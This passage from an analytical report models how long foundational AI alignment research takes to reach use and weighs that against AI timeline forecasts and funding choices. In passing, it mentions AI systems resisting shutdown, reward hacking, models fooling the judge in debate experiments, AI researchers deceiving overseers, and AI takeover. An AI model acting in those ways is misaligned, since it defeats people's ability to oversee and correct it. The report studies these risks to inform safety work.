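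In a 2015 paper, Soares, Fallenstein and two colleagues introduced the term "corrigibility" for an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. They looked for a goal that would give a system no reason either to resist shutdown or to seek it, but none of their candidates met all their requirements. The general idea has had more practical use than the mathematics. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave, in which it asks the model not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI. It is hard to say how much that owes to the 2015 paper, because people had thought about off switches for much longer.

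Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed in 2016, raises a similar question about credit. It is a game in which a person and a robot both try to achieve the person's goals, but only the person knows what they are. The robot therefore has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept correction. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that one could see preference learning as a special case of this game, in which the person communicates only by choosing between clips.

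On that reading, the Berkeley theory reached a product in six years. A historian using the TRACES team's approach might well include it among the origins of ChatGPT. But the theory would probably fail Mansfield's test, since a working version of preference learning already existed in 2012 and didn't need it.

### How the lags compare

Each lag in the table runs from the founding paper described above to the first use this report documents in a deployed system or in a decision about releasing one. A dash marks a line of work whose clearest use so far is in research.

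| Line of research | Founding paper | Clearest use by late 2026 | Lag in years | Still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 2013 | Filters and attack testing, 2026 or earlier | 13 or less | Attackers keep looking for ways past the filters |
| MIRI's agenda | 2014 | Further theory | – | Most of its questions |
| Corrigibility | 2015 | Anthropic's constitution, 2026 (general idea only) | 11 or less | A goal that guarantees it |
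| Logical induction | 2016 | Further theory | – | A practical version |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | 2016 | InstructGPT, 2022 (if preference learning counts) | 6 or – | How to apply the full game |
| Preference learning | 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 | 5 | Reward hacking |
| Interpretability | 2017 | Audit of Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 or earlier | 9 or less | A full account of a model |
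| Debate | 2018 | Training experiments | – | Questions that nobody can check |
| Amplification | 2018 | Toy problems | – | Whether people can divide real questions |

This pattern fits the earlier evidence. Preference learning, which could improve systems that already existed, took about as long to reach practical use as other machine learning methods of the same period. Pure mathematics is the field furthest from patents, and the alignment work closest to it has not yet been used in practice.

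Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote the founding papers on preference learning, debate and amplification, which appeared within 16 months of one another and all came from teams that included OpenAI. Researcher quality and contact with industry, which was associated with faster use in medicine, therefore can't easily explain the difference in lag. The difference probably comes from what each method needed. Preference learning needed only people who could compare two clips, while debate needed systems that could argue, which arrived several years after the paper. The heart-lung machine similarly had to wait for heparin.

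Of these lines of research, preference learning fits the definition of foundational alignment research least well, because its inventors tested it on working systems from the beginning. The five years it took to reach practical use are therefore weak evidence about how long the more theoretical lines will take.

### A long lag or a dead end?

Debate, amplification and logical induction have each gone eight to ten years without a known product. Their lags are censored, meaning they are known only to be at least that long. How much the wait so far should lower hopes for these ideas depends on how soon one would expect a successful idea of the same kind to reach practical use.

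Let *p* be the chance, judged at the start, that an idea will ever find a use, and let *F* be the share of useful ideas that arrive within ten years. If an idea is still unused after ten years, the chance that it will ever be used is

*p*(1 − *F*) ÷ (1 − *pF*).

| How quickly useful ideas arrive | Within ten years (*F*) | Chance of eventual use, if 50% at the start | If 10% at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
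| As slowly as farm research with a late peak | 1% | 50% | 10% |
| Evenly over 40 years | 25% | 43% | 8% |
| As quickly as a typical software improvement might | 90% | 9% | 1% |

Ten years without use are hardly evidence against a theory in the first two rows, but close to decisive in the last. People who disagree about agent foundations will therefore tend to keep disagreeing, because they also disagree about which row applies. A supporter can say that theory for smarter-than-human systems will have no use until such systems exist, which puts *F* near zero. That is a fair reading of what Soares and Fallenstein set out to do, but it means that no number of years without use would count against the theory. A skeptic can reply that a good general theory of reasoning should already help explain some of what today's systems do.

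Intermediate results are more informative than elapsed time. In medicine, discoveries that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years seldom did so later. Debate had its first trials with people after four years and its first clear success in training after eight, so it has passed a roughly similar test. Logical induction has no obvious equivalent milestone, because nobody can run it on a problem of realistic size.

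### Which lines make the list

Anyone choosing this cohort in 2026 already knows which research found a use. Preference learning is an obvious choice because of ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, the 2017 paper might look like one of many attempts to teach simulated robots. Ideas that led nowhere are much easier to forget, so the share of research lines that reached some use is probably higher in the table than in the period's alignment research as a whole.

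A fairer cohort would be drawn from lists that researchers made at the time. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda covers six topics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei, Olah and colleagues published in 2016, names five: avoiding side effects, avoiding reward hacking, supervising systems when human attention is scarce, exploring safely, and coping with unfamiliar situations. Some of these 11 entries overlap, and several are missing from the table above, such as safe exploration and how a system can reason about a more intelligent successor. Neither list has an entry for interpretability, although Olah co-wrote the second and later led much of the interpretability work now used in safety audits.

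## Combining research lags with AI timeline forecasts

Alignment research helps only if developers can use it before the AI systems it concerns arrive. Whether a 17-year lag is too long therefore depends on how much time is left, which nobody knows. A timeline forecast gives a probability distribution over when a given level of AI will arrive. Combining it with a distribution of research lags gives the chance that research started now will be ready in time. If the research is certain to be used eventually and the median lag is 17 years, that chance is about 18% under one prominent forecast and 44% under another.

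### The formula

Let *q* be the chance that a line of research will ever find a use, which earlier formulas called *p*. Let *F(t)* be the share of useful research with a lag of at most *t* years. If AI were certain to arrive in *t* years, the chance of being ready would be *q* × *F(t)*. When the date is uncertain, one works out this product for each possible date and averages the results, giving likelier dates more weight. If a forecast gives probability *w*₁ to arrival in *t*₁ years, *w*₂ to arrival in *t*₂ years and so on, then

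P(ready in time) = *q* × [*w*₁*F*(*t*₁) + *w*₂*F*(*t*₂) + …].

Research from the 2010s needs a different version, because some of it has already gone a decade without use. Let *a* be its present age and *t* its age at the deadline. Judged from the start, the chance of a first use between those two ages was *q*[*F(t)* − *F(a)*], and the chance of no use up to now was 1 − *qF(a)*. Dividing the first by the second gives

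P(ready in time, if still unused at age *a*) = *q*[*F(t)* − *F(a)*] ÷ [1 − *qF(a)*].

Both formulas give the chance that a method is in use, which is an upper limit on the chance that it works.

### Chances for a fixed deadline

A lognormal distribution is a reasonable shape for *F*, because lags can't be negative and a few are very long. The logarithms of the lags then follow a bell curve. If *m* is the median lag and *σ* is the standard deviation of the logarithms,

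*F(t)* = Φ(ln(*t*/*m*) ÷ *σ*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The examples here use *σ* = 0.67, which puts 70% of lags between half the median and twice the median. Battelle's ten innovations have a *σ* of about 0.53, and the middle half of the lags for celebrated medical treatments implies about 0.85, so 0.67 is a compromise.

If the deadline is 5 years away and the median lag is 17 years, ln(5/17) ÷ 0.67 is −1.83, and Φ(−1.83) is about 3%. This is the chance that new research finds a use before the deadline if it is certain to find one eventually (*q* = 1). The table also assumes *q* = 1. Its 7-year median lag comes from Mansfield's surveys, and its 17-year median comes from medicine.

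| Years until the deadline | Median lag of 7 years | Median lag of 17 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 3% |
| 10 | 70% | 21% |
| 15 | 87% | 43% |
| 25 | 97% | 72% |

Only the ratio of the time left to the median lag matters here, so doubling the time left has the same effect as halving every lag.

For short deadlines, the spread of lags matters as well as the median. Research with a 17-year median lag has a 1% chance of being ready within five years using Battelle's *σ*, and a 7.5% chance using the larger medical *σ*.

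Suppose a theory appeared at the end of 2015, is still unused at the end of 2026, and must be ready by the end of 2035. It is 11 years old at the end of 2026 and will be 20 at the deadline. For a 17-year median, *F*(11) is 0.258 and *F*(20) is 0.596. The chance that the theory will be ready in time is (0.596 − 0.258) ÷ (1 − 0.258), or 46%, if *q* is 1, but 11% if *q* is 0.3.

Shortening the median lag to 7 years raises the 46% to 77% if the theory is certain to prove useful. If its usefulness is in doubt, the shorter median lowers the 11% to 7%, because a useful theory would probably have been used already, so 11 years of disuse are stronger evidence that it isn't useful.

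### What current forecasts imply

*Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) reports that, over five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the arrival of artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years away to about 5. In the model, new research with a median lag of 17 years has a 95% chance of being ready within 50 years and a 3% chance of being ready within 5. The change in forecasts therefore changed the outlook for foundational work more than any plausible correction to the lag estimates would.

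Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on risks to humanity's survival, forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. He defines it loosely as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He also describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, with a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years.

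The table divides both forecasts into periods and uses one representative value for the time left in each, measured from the start of 2027. Ord gives only a few points of his distribution, so his column interpolates between them. The last two columns again assume that *q* is 1.

| AI arrives | Years left | Kokotajlo | Ord | Ready, 7-year median | Ready, 17-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 1 | 28% | 10% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
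| 2029–2032 | 4 | 35% | 21% | 20% | 2% |
| 2033–2036 | 8 | 13% | 16% | 58% | 13% |
| 2037–2050 | 16 | 14% | 17% | 89% | 46% |
| After 2050 | 50 | 10% | 36% | nearly 100% | 95% |
| **Average on Kokotajlo's forecast** | | | | 37% | 18% |
| **Average on Ord's forecast** | | | | 65% | 44% |

For the longer lag, using only Kokotajlo's median year would have given 2% instead of 18%, which illustrates why Ord warns against planning around a single year. Nearly nine tenths of the 18% comes from the 24% probability Kokotajlo assigns to years after 2036.

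All four averages are proportional to *q*. If *q* is 0.3, they range from 5% to 19%. The 2015 theory, still unused and with a 17-year median, has an 8% chance on Kokotajlo's forecast and 14% on Ord's. A new line of research with the same *q* and median has slightly lower chances, 5% and 13%. In this example, the older theory's 11-year head start raises its chances slightly more than its lack of use so far lowers them.

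Both forecasts date from March 2026, and several forecasters have since moved to earlier dates. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By August, their forecasts had moved slightly earlier again (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

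The changes in November were larger. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. If only a year is left, even research with a median lag of 7 years has almost no chance of being ready unless it is already well under way.

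The model also assumes that the lag doesn't depend on the timeline, which is probably wrong. Debate had to wait for language models that could hold a conversation, and faster AI progress would have shortened that wait. If AI also speeds up research directly, lags will be shortest in the scenarios where AI arrives soonest.

### How far AI could shorten the lag

Suppose AI can speed up *A* years of a lag by a factor of *s* and can't speed up the other *B* years. The new lag is

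*A*/*s* + *B*.

If AI speeds up 10 years of a 17-year lag fivefold, those 10 years become 2 and the other 7 remain, so the lag falls to 9 years. Even an infinite speedup of those 10 years would leave a lag of 7. Thomas Kwa makes the same argument about programming at AI companies. If half of an engineer's time goes to work other than coding, and that work is a strict bottleneck, no speedup in coding can more than double total output.

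If every lag shrank by the same proportion and the median fell from 17 years to 9, the chance of being ready within 5 years would rise from 3% to 19%. The average chance would rise from 18% to 31% on Kokotajlo's forecast and from 44% to 59% on Ord's. The split between 10 years and 7 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much of a typical lag AI could shorten.

The best direct evidence on the speed of AI R&D comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current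 acceleration. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

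A twofold speedup in AI development shortens the time until AI arrives as well as the time research takes. Suppose AI is 12 years away at the old pace, and a theory has a 17-year lag, of which 10 years can be sped up. The theory would arrive five years late. If everything that can go faster doubles in speed, AI arrives in 6 years and the theory in 10/2 + 7 = 12, six years late. Equal acceleration makes things worse for research with stages that can't be sped up. AI development has such stages too, which would reduce the difference, but METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI development from accelerating further in the next year.

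AI can probably speed up theory more than any other stage, since AI systems produced many new mathematical proofs in 2026. Logical induction and the complexity proofs behind debate are also mathematics, so AI could plausibly do years of such theory in months.

But an open problem in mathematics comes with an exact statement, and anyone can check a formal proof by computer. In foundational alignment research, finding the right statement is often the hard part. Logical induction, for example, needed a definition of good reasoning under logical uncertainty before there was anything to prove. Wiblin, summarizing an interview with Ord, describes the same uncertainty about whether AI research in general mostly needs "hill climbing", meaning steady improvement toward a known goal, or rare creative ideas, such as building intelligence from networks of simple units.

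Experiments have sped up too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. But experiments still need computing power and a suitable model. Researchers can't test a method for supervising superhuman systems on such a system until one exists, and by then the deadline may have passed.

How long adoption takes depends on how the method reaches users. An AI company can change its own training in weeks if it sees a reason to, though DeepSeek took a median of two years to adopt small improvements to its models. A method that needs a regulator or several rival companies to agree will take longer. For technology in general, Cotra (2026) argues in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk concerns the interval between AI that can do the intellectual work and AI that changes the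 physical world. Alignment methods are mostly software, so this interval should be shorter for them than for batteries or spacecraft.

### Should funders favor near-term work?

In the model, a method with a median lag of two years, like DeepSeek's small improvements, has a 71% chance of being ready in time on Kokotajlo's forecast and an 88% chance on Ord's. For theory with a median lag of 17 years, the chances are 18% and 44%. If the two are equally likely to find a use and cost the same, the theory must be worth about four times as much to justify its funding on Kokotajlo's forecast, and twice as much on Ord's.

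Near-term work is also less affected by what Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), called nearsightedness. The further away a problem is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, so early researchers may study the wrong problem, or one that others would have solved anyway with better tools. Ord thought this could easily make specific research done in 2014 worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

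Cotton-Barratt added an argument from diminishing returns in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done. One more unit of work therefore has a benefit proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total work the problem will receive before its deadline. If AI arrives early, less work will have gone into the problem, so each unit counts for more.

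He compared work on AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with work on AI that arrives in the following 50 ("later"):

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (later resources ÷ soon resources).

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave rough estimates, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplied together, these make work done soon about 3.3 times as valuable as later work, even though the researchers thought early AI much less likely. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumed that work done today attracts more work later, at an exponential rate. In that model the ratio was 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favors later work by about 1.5 to 1. He expected the truth to lie between the two results.

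The first estimate has probably changed the most since 2015. Ord's 2026 forecast gives about a 60% chance of transformative AI within 20 years and 24% in the 50 years after that, a ratio of 2.5. If the other estimates had stayed the same, work on the soon problem would now come out ahead in both models, by about 38 to 1 and 8 to 1. But they have surely changed too, because many more people now work on that problem. Twenty years is also long enough for a good deal of theory to reach practical use, so Cotton-Barratt's argument is stronger against planning for the 2060s than against foundational research.

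One objection is that people already favor near-term work enough. Ord (2026) thinks that governments and academics should do more to prepare for early AI, but that professionals who work on AI risk already hedge heavily against it and may even be betting on it, though he admits it is hard to know what everyone is working on. A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* replied that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI comes early.

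That is probably right for skills and research teams, but less so for the methods themselves. A filter for today's language models may be of little use if the leading AI of 2040 works differently. The commenter's point also doesn't help if near-term methods come into use without solving the problem, as happened with preference learning.

### The value of foundations if AI takes longer

Supporters of foundational work can accept all of the model's numbers. They expect the work to fail if AI arrives in 2029 and fund it in case AI arrives in 2045. Ord (2026) lists foundational research, starting research fields and training students among the kinds of work that can bring substantial benefits after several years. He thinks people who work on transformative AI probably underrate anything that needs five years or more.

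His main example is a book that takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline. He guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

The discount is much larger for theory. On the same forecast, research with a median lag of 17 years keeps 44% of its value and research with a median lag of 7 years keeps 65%. A project twice as good as the alternative would roughly break even at 44%, and Ord says it isn't unusual for a person's best option to be several times better than the second best.

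Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares how much difference people can make if AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each scenario is. It estimates that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, largely because slower change makes it easier to prevent a few people from gaining control of everything. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to cut it by more than about 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do more good there.

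They conclude that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that condition, while funders probably do more good in the 2035 scenario because money takes time to spend well. They call the note rough and are not very confident in it. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney similarly concludes that staff at leading AI companies should focus more on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all believe the same forecast.

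If theory will pay off only when there is plenty of time, it might be better to start it later. In the model, a five-year delay in starting research with a 17-year median lag lowers its chance of paying off in time from 44% to 38% on Ord's forecast and from 18% to 13% on Kokotajlo's. Waiting would still be the better choice if the information gained by waiting made the research about 20% more valuable on Ord's forecast, or 40% on Kokotajlo's. Ord's nearsightedness argument suggests that the gain could be much larger.

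More people may also be available later. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of AI safety's funding and many of its people, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, a field would be 2.6 to 9.3 times as large after ten years, and today's work by one researcher would be a small part of the total.

The argument against delaying is that the field won't grow unless people keep working in it. Ord's 2014 essay advised delaying specific research, except when early work would show which problems matter, give the subject academic credibility or attract others. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, an older analysis from the Center on Long-Term Risk, also concluded that funders should probably be spending more now. Ord advised concentrating on strategy and growth "over the next decade", which ended in 2024, so by his reasoning the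 time for specific research has largely come.

Ord's essay also gave another reason to start early. Some research needs a long series of steps, each of which must finish before the next begins, so adding more people later can't make up for lost time. He was less certain of this reason than of his others, because the examples he knew from business lasted a couple of years at most. Medicine and farming have had much longer sequences, though in many of them the researchers were waiting for money or attention rather than for the previous step.

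### Starting theories that AI can finish

If AI can prove theorems quickly, researchers could use the remaining years to pose the right problems and leave most of the proofs to AI. This would shorten the theoretical part of the lag and make foundational work worth funding even for fairly early deadlines.

One objection to starting the research now is that AI able to finish it could also start it. Suppose a theory needs between 1 and 100 more years of work at today's pace, with each doubling in that range equally likely. Suppose also that AI systems that do research ten times as fast as people will be available in four years, one year before the deadline. They will do ten years' worth of work in that year, which gives a 50% chance of finishing. Starting now adds four years' worth and raises the chance to 57%. If the AI systems are 100 times as fast as people, they will finish by the deadline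 even without the early work.

The value of early work therefore has to come from the direction it sets, because its quantity will hardly matter. Defining the problem clearly could keep a lot of AI labor from being wasted. People also need to understand the subject well enough to judge the results. Even when a computer can check that a proof is correct, people have to judge whether the theorem describes the system a company is about to release. AI systems doing the research could fool people who can't evaluate it, just as models fooled the judge in the debate experiments.

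Another difficulty is that the plan needs a period in which AI is good enough to do alignment research but not yet too dangerous to rely on. Researchers at Forethought think this period is more likely to be long if timelines are long, because AI will then probably improve more slowly near the end. They also note that using weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones works less well when capabilities rise rapidly. The plan therefore helps less with early deadlines than it first appears to, though even a few months of very fast theoretical work could be valuable if people had already stated the problems.

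### Seeking more time

MIRI, which had produced much of the foundational alignment work of the 2010s, concluded instead in its January 2024 strategy update that the field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It made policy and communications its main priorities and called for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It continued to fund some technical research but had become less hopeful that the work would produce results in time.

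MIRI's main reason was that researchers had made too little progress compared with what it thought necessary, including in one of its own research programs, which it had described in 2020 as largely a failure. Its expectations about timing supported the same conclusion. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. In the model, new research with a median lag of 17 years has a 17% chance of being ready within nine years, even if it is certain to find a use eventually.

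Extra time raises these figures considerably. Moving a deadline from 5 years to 10 raises the chance from 3% to 21% for a 17-year median, and from 31% to 70% for a 7-year one. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, a five-year delay in every scenario would raise the average for the 17-year median from 18% to 30%. Using AI to cut that median to 9 years would produce almost the same gain, but a delay would help every line of research, including those AI can't speed up.

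The main objection is that governments may not agree to a halt or be able to enforce one. MIRI largely accepts this. It wrote that such policy efforts seemed very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

Support for slowing down has since spread to people who build AI. According to Jack Clark's newsletter, about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed a 2026 statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They included Anthropic's chief executive and chief scientists and cofounders of several leading companies. Developing tools for a slowdown is a much smaller commitment than the halt MIRI wants. Christiano goes further than the statement and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

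Some of MIRI's critics dispute its pessimism about research. One commenter on the strategy update thought researchers might solve technical alignment within ten years, because perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Conceptual work can also show no visible progress until it suddenly succeeds, as it did for Einstein, Newton and Darwin.

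The small number of attempts is a good reason not to set *q* too low. The three scientists are weaker evidence, because a list of famous breakthroughs leaves out the failures. A sudden insight also doesn't shorten the years between publication and use. For example, doctors had no practical arm cuff until 68 years after Poiseuille's manometer.

Lisa, a MIRI staff member named in the update, dissented for a more practical reason. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term, and wanted the organization to focus on technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. Such research could be put to use quickly because it would answer questions policymakers are already asking, and it could make a slowdown easier to enforce.

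A pause could also lengthen some lags, because it would delay any method that can't be tested without more capable models. It would slow purely mathematical work very little, and researchers could keep studying existing models, which they still understand poorly. A pause might slow debate and amplification more, because it would postpone the systems needed to test them fully.
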